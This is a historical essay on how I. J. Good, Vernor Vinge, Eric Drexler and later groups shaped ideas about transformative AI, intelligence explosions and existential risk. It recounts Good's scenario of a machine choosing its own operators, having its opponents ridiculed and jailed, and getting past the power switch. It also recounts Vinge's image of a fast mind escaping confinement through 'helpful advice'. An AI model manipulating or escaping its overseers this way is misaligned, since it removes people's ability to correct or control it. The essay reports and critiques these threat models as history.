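# How early writers and communities shaped ideas about transformative AI

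## Terms, people and dates

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People were already writing about such machines in the late 1950s, when the most impressive programs played checkers and proved geometry theorems. Over the next six decades, their ideas spread through essays, science fiction, e-mail lists, a small research institute and a group of Oxford philosophers before reaching large donors and the companies that now build AI.

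In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist who expected machines to surpass people within decades, at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. Rees likened belief in a coming "singularity" to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call that scepticism perfectly reasonable, since nobody had yet supported the idea with a formal theory or observations. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, made the risks of advanced AI one of its major priorities.

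The change came partly from the technology, since neural networks improved sharply after 2012. But the donors also needed a vocabulary, arguments and people to talk to, and a fairly small set of writers and groups had already supplied these. Knowing who they were also helps in weighing the evidence for the worry about AI, because twenty people who each reached it alone are better evidence than twenty who subscribed to the same mailing list. Luke Muehlhauser, who headed the Singularity Institute, a research organisation devoted to AI risk, made a similar point in defence of his timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), arguing that a history can help people judge how often others reach such conclusions independently.

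### The terms

"Transformative AI" is the newest of the main terms. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced it as "our term" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016). He wanted to classify AI by its impact on the world and leave aside debates about machine consciousness. He roughly defined it as AI that drives a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, a system qualifies if it could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, if it could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of all wages in 2016, or if it drives the transition directly, as a surveillance system or a weapon might. Open Philanthropy later added a note on how large a change it meant, because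 other people call much smaller things transformative.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field, and deliberately left open how anyone would build one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had used "ultraintelligent machine" for nearly the same idea. Transformative AI is a looser term, since a system that greatly sped up a few important sciences could qualify even if it remained poor at everything else.

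"Intelligence explosion" is Good's 1965 term for a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in machines. Designing machines is intellectual work, so machines that did it better than people could design still better machines. Good had already described the process in a lecture that IBM printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959).

The singularity, in Vinge's sense, is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and earlier ways of predicting the future fail. An intelligence explosion is a mechanism, while the singularity is a limit on foresight, and one could believe in either without the other. Writers often treat the two as the same thing. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, offered "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events. "Singularity" also has an older, vaguer use. Bostrom (2005), in *A History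 of Transhumanist Thought*, quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "singularity" in human history. The passage is about accelerating technology and does not mention thinking machines.

An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. The term covers asteroids and engineered viruses as well as AI. Bostrom popularized it in a 2002 paper.

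Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. Many of the people who first discussed AI risk online met through transhumanist groups. The best known of these groups was the Extropians, who formed around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s and ran a busy e-mail list.

Some of these terms are newer than the writers they are applied to. Good never used the term "transformative AI", and Bostrom had not yet defined existential risk when Good wrote or when Vinge published his 1993 essay. Muehlhauser's timeline begins with the English novelist Samuel Butler, who feared in 1863 that machines would come to rule the world, and lists him under "existential risk". Muehlhauser also finds a "treacherous turn" (an AI hides its growing strength until it can act against people) in a 1977 novel, using a phrase from a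 book by Bostrom that was still unpublished when Muehlhauser wrote. Such labels help modern readers see a resemblance, but they also make scattered writers look like early members of a single school, which a historian would have to demonstrate.

### The people and the dates

I. J. Good was a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote novels, and his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* popularized the word "singularity". Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed molecular nanotechnology, which means building objects with machines that place molecules, in his book *Engines of Creation*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute to work on Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to people as it grows more capable. Bostrom,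 a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote the book *Superintelligence*. Anna Salamon did research at the Singularity Institute and later led the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Seth Baum, an American risk analyst, co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank.

| Year | Text or institution |
|---|---|
| 1959 | IBM prints Good's lecture on machines that design better machines |
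| 1965 | Good coins "intelligence explosion" |
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation* and starts the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson |
| 1991 | The Extropians' e-mail list begins |
| 1993 | Vinge presents *The Coming Technological Singularity* |
| 1998 | Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
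| 2002 | Bostrom publishes his paper on existential risks |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2009 | LessWrong, a group blog, grows out of Yudkowsky's essays |
| 2011 | Baum and Tony Barrett found the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
| 2012 | Salamon and others found the Center for Applied Rationality |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority; Karnofsky defines transformative AI |
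| 2021 | Dario Amodei, one of Karnofsky's technical advisers in 2016, co-founds the AI company Anthropic |
| 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes; Karnofsky leaves Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving |

### Priority, uptake and effect

Any claim that one entry in this table influenced the next needs evidence beyond their order. How much evidence it needs depends on what "influence" means. It can mean priority (stating an idea first), uptake (other people adopting the idea) or effect (a change in what people do).

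In 1970 Good proposed that somebody start an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine, and he hoped to see the safeguards thoroughly discussed by 1980. In the record Muehlhauser assembled, Good was the first to propose this. Thirty years later Yudkowsky founded an institute that fits Good's description rather well, but he could have had the same idea without seeing Good's paper. A citation, a letter or a recollection would be needed to connect them, and the proposal had an effect only if somebody acted differently because of it.

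Good described self-improving AI in 1959, six years before the date usually given. His 1959 text describes a machine that designs a better machine, an "explosion" as the result, and a need to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Bostrom writes that Good "first clearly stated" the hypothesis in 1965, and Burden and colleagues also begin with the 1965 paper. Von Neumann had a related idea earlier still. He said in lectures of 1949 that automata above a certain complexity might build ever more complex successors, in a synthesis that could become "explosive". Whether he or Good came first depends on how much of the idea one requires, since von Neumann was discussing complexity, while Good was discussing intelligence and what would happen to people.

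Standard accounts misdate the first use of the word "transhumanism", although this is the easiest part of the history to check. Bostrom dates it to a 1957 book by the biologist Julian Huxley. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, traces Huxley's idea to a sketch of February 1951 and a public lecture later that year. A French article, *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), confirms the lecture and corrects a date of 1927 that had spread through several academic papers. It also relays a conjecture that Huxley took the word from W. D. Lighthall, a Canadian essayist writing in 1940. When the Oxford English Dictionary added the word in 2008, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank close to the movement, published a notice, *OED adds "transhumanism"*, that still placed Huxley's coinage "only fifty years" earlier.

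Uptake is harder to trace, because the evidence consists of citations, archives and testimony, and much of the early discussion took place in settings where people rarely cited anything. Muehlhauser reported that discussions on the Extropians mailing list before 1998 were private by agreement among subscribers. When a reader pointed out that the available archive held messages from 1996 and 1997, he replied that he had probably got the year wrong. Even with the corrected date, about the first five years of the list are missing from the public record. According to Bostrom, many people first encountered transhumanist views on that list in the mid-1990s. Historians therefore have to rely on people's memories for part of the period when these ideas were spreading.

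To judge an idea's effect, one looks at money, careers and decisions. Open Philanthropy has stated that it began to fund work on AI risk partly because it thought AI could be transformative. This is good evidence that an idea influenced funding, but much weaker evidence of whose idea it was. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and he wrote that this view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations". The technical advisers he had talked to most were close friends he had met through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give. In Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he also saw "much room for debate" in the decision to rank the cause so high. The evidence available at the time therefore did not settle the decision, and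 the people he listened to may have mattered a good deal, though there is no transcript of what they told him.

### Histories by participants and opponents

The main weakness of the sources is that so many of the people who wrote them took part in the events. Bostrom's history is the clearest example. He appears in it in the third person, as one of four named thinkers who gave reasons to expect human-level AI before 2050, and as a founder of the World Transhumanist Association. He explains that the association set out to develop a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. The article was peer reviewed, but by a journal that began as the association's own *Journal of Transhumanism*. I don't think this makes the article unreliable about who founded what, and it is often the best source on such matters, but a founder's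 account of why his organisation was needed deserves less trust.

Muehlhauser's posts are a more mixed case. He ran the institute that Yudkowsky had founded, and he wrote partly to reduce "unwarranted hero worship". He found that the ideas had grown over many decades as they passed from person to person, and had not come from "a Few Great Men". This conclusion carries some weight because it did not favour his own institute's founder. But he listed only ideas that bear on AI as a potential catastrophe, and a reader complained that he had left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, where his timeline stops. The reader answered that nobody bothers to criticise a hypothesis until it becomes popular. This seems right, so although the timeline shows that some people had the worry early, we cannot tell from it how many others considered the worry and dismissed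 it.

Later accounts also draw on earlier ones. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article by pedrochaves on the Alignment Forum, openly summarises Muehlhauser's series, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence. Muehlhauser also helped pass on the ideas whose history he recorded. Open Philanthropy kept a copy of his timeline on its website, and by 2016 Karnofsky was relying on his review of AI forecasts.

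Transhumanists and their critics both choose ancestors for the movement. Dunér, a historian of ideas at Lund University, observes that transhumanists like to trace it to Renaissance humanism and the Enlightenment. Max More even suggested a new calendar starting in 1620, the year of Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum*. Huxley tends to get credit for little more than the word "transhumanism". He was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, which makes him a useful forefather for critics to cite. Dunér finds that they often bring up eugenics without clearly establishing the connection. She also argues that Huxley helped shape transhumanist thinking, but she supports this with his papers and names the rivals she disagrees with. The nearest equivalent to her work for AI risk is the chapter by Burden and colleagues, who work in the field whose growth into "a rigorous, academic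 discipline" they describe.

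## Good, Vinge and the idea of the singularity

In a 1951 text quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He expected the machines to pull ahead by learning. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried more about speed. He warned in 1960 that because people act slowly, they could lose control of a machine unless their understanding of it kept up with its performance.

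Von Neumann's 1949 lectures on automata that build more complex successors are closer to Good's idea than his more famous remark about a coming singularity, which Ulam reported in 1958. Even Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, conceded that von Neumann appeared to have ordinary progress in mind in that remark.

Good had worked with Turing, and in his 1959 text he passed on something Wiener had told him about the origins of research on nerve networks. But when he later gave references for the intelligence explosion, he cited his own writing, going back to a book review. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior once it could do its own programming. That places the germ of the idea seven years before his December 1958 lecture, although the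 review describes a threshold rather than an explosion.

### Good's argument

The version that everybody quotes comes from 1965, and it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
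5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument is simple, but it is not the "simple and elegant proof" that a writer for Gizmodo has called it. The third step follows from the first two almost by definition, but the fourth does not. An explosion requires improvements that are large, continuing and fast, and Good simply wrote that it would "unquestionably" happen. The argument also assumes that somebody can build the first machine.

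Good defended that assumption with estimates of cost. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but the human form took only the last million, so he thought most of the work lay in reaching the lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

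In 1965 Good responded to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. He did not explain how he arrived at the factor of two. If going from human-level to ultraintelligent machines cost a thousand times as much instead, human-level machines might exist for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

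Good based his valuation of the ultraintelligent machine on another author's estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant.

The paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good later came to think that "survival" should read "extinction". Barrat's account is second-hand, but it fits the doubts Good was already publishing in the 1960s.

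### Docility and the 1970 proposal

The condition about docility is strange because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to keep it that way. In 1959 Good had described the requirement as giving machines the aim of serving human beings. That may not be enough either, as science fiction had already suggested. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published in 1947, robots directed to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist. Good himself remarked in 1965 that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

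Good returned to the problem in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), a survey that sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. He expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to consider the dangers. He argued that even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its consequences, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. This has since become a standard argument for starting early.

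Some people had suggested that the operators should stand ready to cut the power. In Good's answer, which Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who did not fear for their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprison or execute them if it had to. Good concluded that people must watch the motives of machines as they watch those of politicians. His scenario is a better argument than the bare claim that a clever machine would find some way out, because at the start it requires only that people follow the machine's advice, not physical force.

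Nobody seems to have started the association in the ten years Good had allowed for the discussion. Good also kept the idea of asking the machine for help. In 1982 he observed that philosophers had not settled their problems in 2,500 years, and he could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it the questions.

### Vinge's fiction

Good had complained that people seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction. Vinge wrote science fiction, and he came to the subject through a difficulty with his work. It is hard to write a convincing character who is far more intelligent than oneself, and his 1993 essay described how writers who tried to tell realistic stories about future technology felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their most fantastic inventions millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations soon led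 to something unknowable.

His stories can be read as ways around that wall. *Bookworm, Run!* (1966) is about a chimpanzee with a computer-amplified mind. In *True Names* (1981), hackers meet in a shared virtual world, where two of them take over so much computing power that they briefly think on a superhuman scale. Their enemy is a neglected security program that has slowly grown. The novella depicts two possibilities that Vinge later listed in his essay, that people might merge with computers and that a network might awaken without anyone planning it. It also reached AI researchers, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote an afterword for it in 1984.

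Vinge named the idea in a one-page column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, as impossible to see through as the centre of a black hole, which physicists also call a singularity.

Vinge left the singularity out of *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). A few people skip the crucial years in suspended time, emerge to find the Earth empty, and argue about whether humanity died or turned into something else. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) has superintelligences, one of them murderous, but Vinge invented a law of physics that keeps them out of most of the galaxy, so that characters of roughly human ability still have a role. His fiction explored life before, after and alongside the singularity, but mostly avoided depicting it from the inside.

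### The 1993 essay

Vinge presented the essay in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and a slightly changed version appeared in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

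Vinge counted the number of routes as a reason for confidence. It gives some reason, but the first three all depend on better hardware, as he said himself, so they could fail together. His date depended on hardware too. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

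He also described what failure would look like. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which would leave the machines of 1992 up to ten orders of magnitude short. In that case hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, since nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it, and nothing would ever "wake up". (Bostrom later made a hardware forecast of his own.)

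Vinge did not think anyone could stop the singularity if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned one would only ensure that someone else got it first. Good had been more hopeful about rivalry between states. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under the United Nations, and he supposed that an American and a Russian machine would decide to connect to each other.

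Vinge disagreed with both Good and Drexler about control. Against Good, he argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees, and he complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. This is a reasonable criticism of the 1965 paper, the only one of Good's that Vinge cited, but it is unfair to Good himself, who had written about extermination in 1959 and about operators losing control of the switch in 1970.

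Drexler believed that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge disagreed, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year's thinking in about half a minute of the masters' time, and would eventually find a way to escape. In the version of the essay that Muehlhauser quotes, the prisoner gets out by giving "helpful advice", much as Good's machine does. The thought experiment shows that a fast mind would have plenty of time to look for an exit, but not that every prison has one, and much would depend on what the masters let in and out. Vinge also objected that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

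Vinge wrote that people could still set the initial conditions, though it may be unclear which nudge is the right one, as with an avalanche. He suggested amplifying human intelligence. Good had also described close partnerships of people and machines, but only as a stage before the ultraintelligent machine arrived. Vinge thought partnership might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans and engineers would only need to build on the result.

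Most of the projects Vinge listed were modest. He wanted teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, programs that take guidance from users as well as giving it, and network access that does not tie people to one place. He thought the Internet was progressing faster than anything else on the list and that people vastly underestimated it. He also considered bolder projects, such as experiments on animal embryos and brain electrodes, which he thought would help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second.

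Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that it was not. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and people carry millions of years of evolved aggression, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. He still recommended amplification, mainly because it would give people more options.

### Must self-improvement be fast?

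In a 1962 note, Good defined "explosive" to mean far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, and he expected giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. Vinge thought the decisive change might take a month or two, or even a day or two.

Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how long each design takes and how much it improves on the last. Suppose the first machine needs two years to design its successor. If each later design takes half as long as the one before it, any number of designs will fit into four years. If every design takes two years, ten of them take twenty. The gains might also shrink. If they halved each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the machines would never become more than about 46% better than the first one, however quickly they worked. We can't tell from Good's premises which of these to expect, because each machine is better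 at design but also harder to improve on.

Vinge drew on evolution to argue that machines could speed up progress. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world. People can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines could do so much faster still. This is a good reason to expect fast thinking but a weaker one to expect fast science, because experiments, factories and clinical trials would still take time. Good's second machine would also take time to build, since it was to be larger as well as cleverer.

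Good's other argument was that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", after which there would be only a short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many. In 1959 he therefore concluded that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. But the premise has not held up well. By 1962 Good himself was describing machines of modest intelligence that would be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and translating languages. By 1993 Vinge could point to programs for algebra and engineering design that had already taken over much routine work. If machines become useful well before they can replace their designers, the transition will be longer even if nobody tries to lengthen it.

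The doubts about speed go back to the same early texts. In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which he thought unlikely, and whether very large brains might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can. He proposed specially bred human geniuses as a fallback. An editor of the volume added a note that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The general point is sound, though the editor's example, psychical research, was a poor one.

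Self-improvement might still be fast. Its speed is an empirical question about returns to research, and neither man had the data to answer it. An intelligence explosion that took thirty years would still transform society, but it would leave far more time for the safeguards that Good wanted people to discuss.

### Does "unpredictable" follow from "more intelligent"?

Others claimed before Vinge that prediction fails. Good wrote in 1965 that the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way". In a 1974 article, *The Ignorance Explosion*, Julius Lukasiewicz thought it unlikely that a merely intelligent man could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. He also wrote that human survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is Good's opening sentence with "may" added. This shared wording is better evidence that Lukasiewicz drew on Good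 than similar ideas alone would be.

Vinge's case for unpredictability has a sound basis. A weak chess player cannot reliably predict a grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as a grandmaster. But the weak player can confidently predict who will win. Greater ability makes the moves harder to predict but the outcome easier, provided we know what the stronger player is trying to achieve. Vinge's conclusion about machines therefore needs another premise, that nobody will know their goals or that those goals will change. He may be right about that, but it does not follow from the machines' intelligence.

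Vinge, too, still made predictions about superhuman minds. He forecast that they would escape confinement, that parts of them could merge and copy themselves, and that they might keep human-level minds as components for routine jobs, a prospect he found more frightening than extinction. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from studying "strong superhumanity", meaning a different quality of mind and not just a faster human one. He compared a mind that was only faster to a dog's mind running at high speed, which might not reach a human insight in a thousand years.

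The claim that the singularity makes the future unpredictable is best taken in a limited form. People cannot foresee particular inventions or ideas that are beyond them, and long-range forecasts will fail if they assume that humans make the decisions. But physical limits will still apply, and people can still have some general expectations about what a capable agent with a known goal would do. If people could predict nothing, Vinge's own warnings would have no basis, because there would be no more reason to fear the singularity than to look forward to it. The economist Robin Hanson organised an online debate about such questions in 1998.

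### The optimists and Martin Rees

Moravec agreed with Vinge that intelligent machines were dangerous but wanted to build them anyway. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that they "threaten our existence" but that people have very little choice but to rush towards them. He argued that sooner or later there will be a deadly virus or an asteroid, or the sun will expand, and that only a large, diverse and fast-growing culture can hope to deal with all such events. Good had made a similar claim about human survival, but in Moravec's version the culture might survive even if people did not.

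Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, was optimistic about people as well. Burden and colleagues quote his view that with strong AI "a creation of biology has finally mastered its own intelligence". He expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress. Vinge had sketched a similar best case, in which humans became their own successors and lived as long as the universe allowed, but he doubted whether a mind that grew for so long would have much sympathy for the person it had once been. The two men largely agreed about how capable machines would become but disagreed about whether anyone would control that capability, a question that hardware trends could not settle.

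Rees placed Kurzweil and Vinge at or beyond the visionary fringe. His comparison with the Rapture has some basis in the texts, since Vinge wrote of immortality and ended his essay with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson about God as a mind beyond human comprehension. Rees's verdict was also fair on the evidence available in 2003, but it lumps together claims of very different quality. It is much more modest to claim that machines might surpass people, and that their makers might then fail to control them, than to give a date for the transformation of everything. Readers can assess Good's argument about the power switch without believing in a singularity.

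The dates do deserve suspicion:

| Forecast | Expected event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989, if within a century at all |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that set off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before 2001 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
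| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |

The dates Good predicted for an ultraintelligent machine have all passed without one. This shows that a strong intuition about feasibility can be wrong by decades, but it does not refute his argument about what such a machine would do if one were built.

As of October 2026, the period in which Vinge expected the singularity has a little over four years left. His criterion was that greater-than-human intelligence should be driving progress, including the creation of still more intelligent successors, and that progress should be much faster as a result. The most relevant evidence is therefore how much of the design of new AI systems is done by existing ones, how much human direction those systems still need, and whether they make the work faster. High test scores would not settle the question, because Vinge already believed in 1993 that a person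 with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he did not call that the singularity. He also expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work beforehand, so job losses alone would show only that the lead-up he described was under way.

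## Drexler and the first nanotechnology movement

The better machines that Good and Vinge imagined would still take time to build. In 1986, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described a technology that would build them quickly and very cheaply. The book, written for general readers, attracted an enthusiastic public to nanotechnology years before most of the scientists who now call their work nanotechnology began using the term. Those scientists later received nearly all the government money for nanotechnology, and several wanted no association with Drexler.

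The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for machining to tolerances of a micrometre or less, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999). Drexler later used it for the control of individual atoms and molecules.

### The assembler

Drexler divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in huge numbers at once. Molecular technology would put them exactly where engineers want them. Living cells already do some of this. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA.

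Drexler expected engineers to start from there. They would learn to design new proteins, then use protein machines to build tougher machines out of metal, ceramic or diamond. These would hold a small reactive molecule as a tool and bring it to a chosen spot on a larger workpiece, where a chemical bond would form. By repeating this step, a programmed machine could build a complex object a few atoms at a time. Drexler called such a machine an assembler and thought it could make almost anything the laws of nature permit. In the Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a later popular book, Drexler and his co-authors suggested a simpler picture, an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms.

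An assembler could also make another assembler. One working alone would take far too long to produce anything visible. But if each could copy itself in a thousand seconds, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, and a single assembler would become about 69 billion, as long as the raw materials and energy lasted.

Drexler answered doubts that assemblers were feasible mostly by pointing to biology. Heat shakes molecules, but cells copy DNA with fewer than one error in 100 billion operations because enzymes proofread the copy. The uncertainty principle blurs the positions of electrons much more than those of whole atoms. He thought evolution had never produced an assembler because a living thing cannot shut down while it replaces its protein machinery. He concluded that assemblers "definitely are feasible" and that the new technology would sweep the world within ten to fifty years (1996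 to 2036).

This is a strong argument for molecular machines in general but a weaker one for assemblers. A ribosome works in water and does one kind of job, joining amino acids into a chain. An assembler would have to carry out many different reactions on demand, often in a vacuum, which no cell does.

Drexler tried to close the gap in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his MIT doctoral thesis. He argued from known physics and chemistry about what properties systems of molecular machines could have. His own organisation, the Foresight Institute, calls this method "exploratory engineering", which means working out what people could make with tools that do not exist yet. Such work can show that a design breaks no known law, but not that anybody can find a way to build it. The economist Robin Hanson admires the book. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that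 little in it is "likely to be very wrong", though he complained that Drexler's other books go well beyond physical science. The popular book had come out six years before *Nanosystems*, and Muehlhauser later blamed this order for some of the hostility of established scientists.

### Abundance, grey goo and thinking machines

Drexler expected assemblers to make space travel cheap, cure almost every disease and let people postpone old age indefinitely. People who would die before such medicine arrived could be frozen in the hope of a later cure, a practice called cryonics. He compared the coming change to the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons combined.

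Drexler also warned that nanotechnology might end life on Earth. In the scenario that became famous as "grey goo", self-copying machines live on sunlight, spread on the wind and consume every living thing. University of Toronto Magazine describes this as a theoretical extreme, but science fiction writers liked it, and Michael Crichton used it in his 2002 novel *Prey*. Drexler worried about deliberate abuse too, including arms races and governments using the technology to oppress their citizens.

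In the book, Drexler treats artificial intelligence mainly as a way to design things. Engineers cannot plan the position of every atom in a large object by hand, so he expected machines to automate engineering design and much of scientific inquiry. He left open whether they would be conscious. He expected assemblers to make computers smaller and faster, and better design programs to speed up the work on assemblers. This is a feedback loop like Good's, with faster manufacturing added. Drexler also considered thinking machines a danger in their own right, alongside the replicators.

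Drexler opposed a ban on nanotechnology because he thought it would drive the work underground or offshore. Vinge later made much the same argument about AI. Drexler preferred sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, assemblers that could make only approved products, and development by a large, open consortium. He also proposed that, before anyone made policy, impartial juries in "fact forums" should settle disputed scientific questions, such as the one he later argued over with the chemist Richard Smalley.

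People in computing were among the first to discuss the book. Marvin Minsky wrote the foreword, in which he called the thinking "technically sound" and suggested that engineers might assemble trillions of tiny processors into intelligent machines. Moravec (1986) reviewed the book in *Technology Review* that October. COMPUTE! (1987), a home-computer magazine, warned readers that replicators could make human muscle and mind irrelevant.

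### The Foresight Institute

Drexler and Christine Peterson, his wife at the time, based the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto. They sent out newsletters and briefing papers and found their keenest audience among programmers.

In *Critique of Nanotechnology* (*Whole Earth Review*, summer 1990), Garfinkel recalled a Nanotechnology Study Group from his student days at MIT. The group handed out drawings of gears, bearings and memory circuits made of atoms. Its members, who were computer scientists, assumed that some such devices would work. They preferred to discuss what nanorobots would do for medicine and warfare, and what would happen if an army of them got out of control.

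Garfinkel thought nanotechnology attracted programmers because it resembled things they already used, such as functions that call themselves and problems split among thousands of processors. Drexler replied that chemists and physicists were best placed to criticise his proposals but tended to focus on what they could study today. He argued that computer scientists were really engineers and were used to technological revolutions. Both explanations may be true, but neither is a reason to trust programmers about chemistry. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and Foresight director, later told MIT Technology Review that his colleagues were comfortable with assemblers because "You can do it on a computer."

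The institute tried to bring in chemists. About 150 people came to its first research conference, in October 1989, but more than half of the talks dealt with policy, the theory of computation, social consequences or Drexler's own ideas. The November 1998 conference drew about 300 people, including more than 120 from universities and government laboratories. Its keynote speaker was Steven Chu, a physicist who had won a Nobel Prize for manipulating atoms.

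Supporters who made a five-year commitment became Senior Associates and could attend smaller gatherings. At a 1995 gathering, they planned to work on technical paths to nanotechnology, computer security and an analysis of nanotechnology in fiction. In 1999 the institute invited 200 people to a weekend it billed as a "NanoSchmoozathon".

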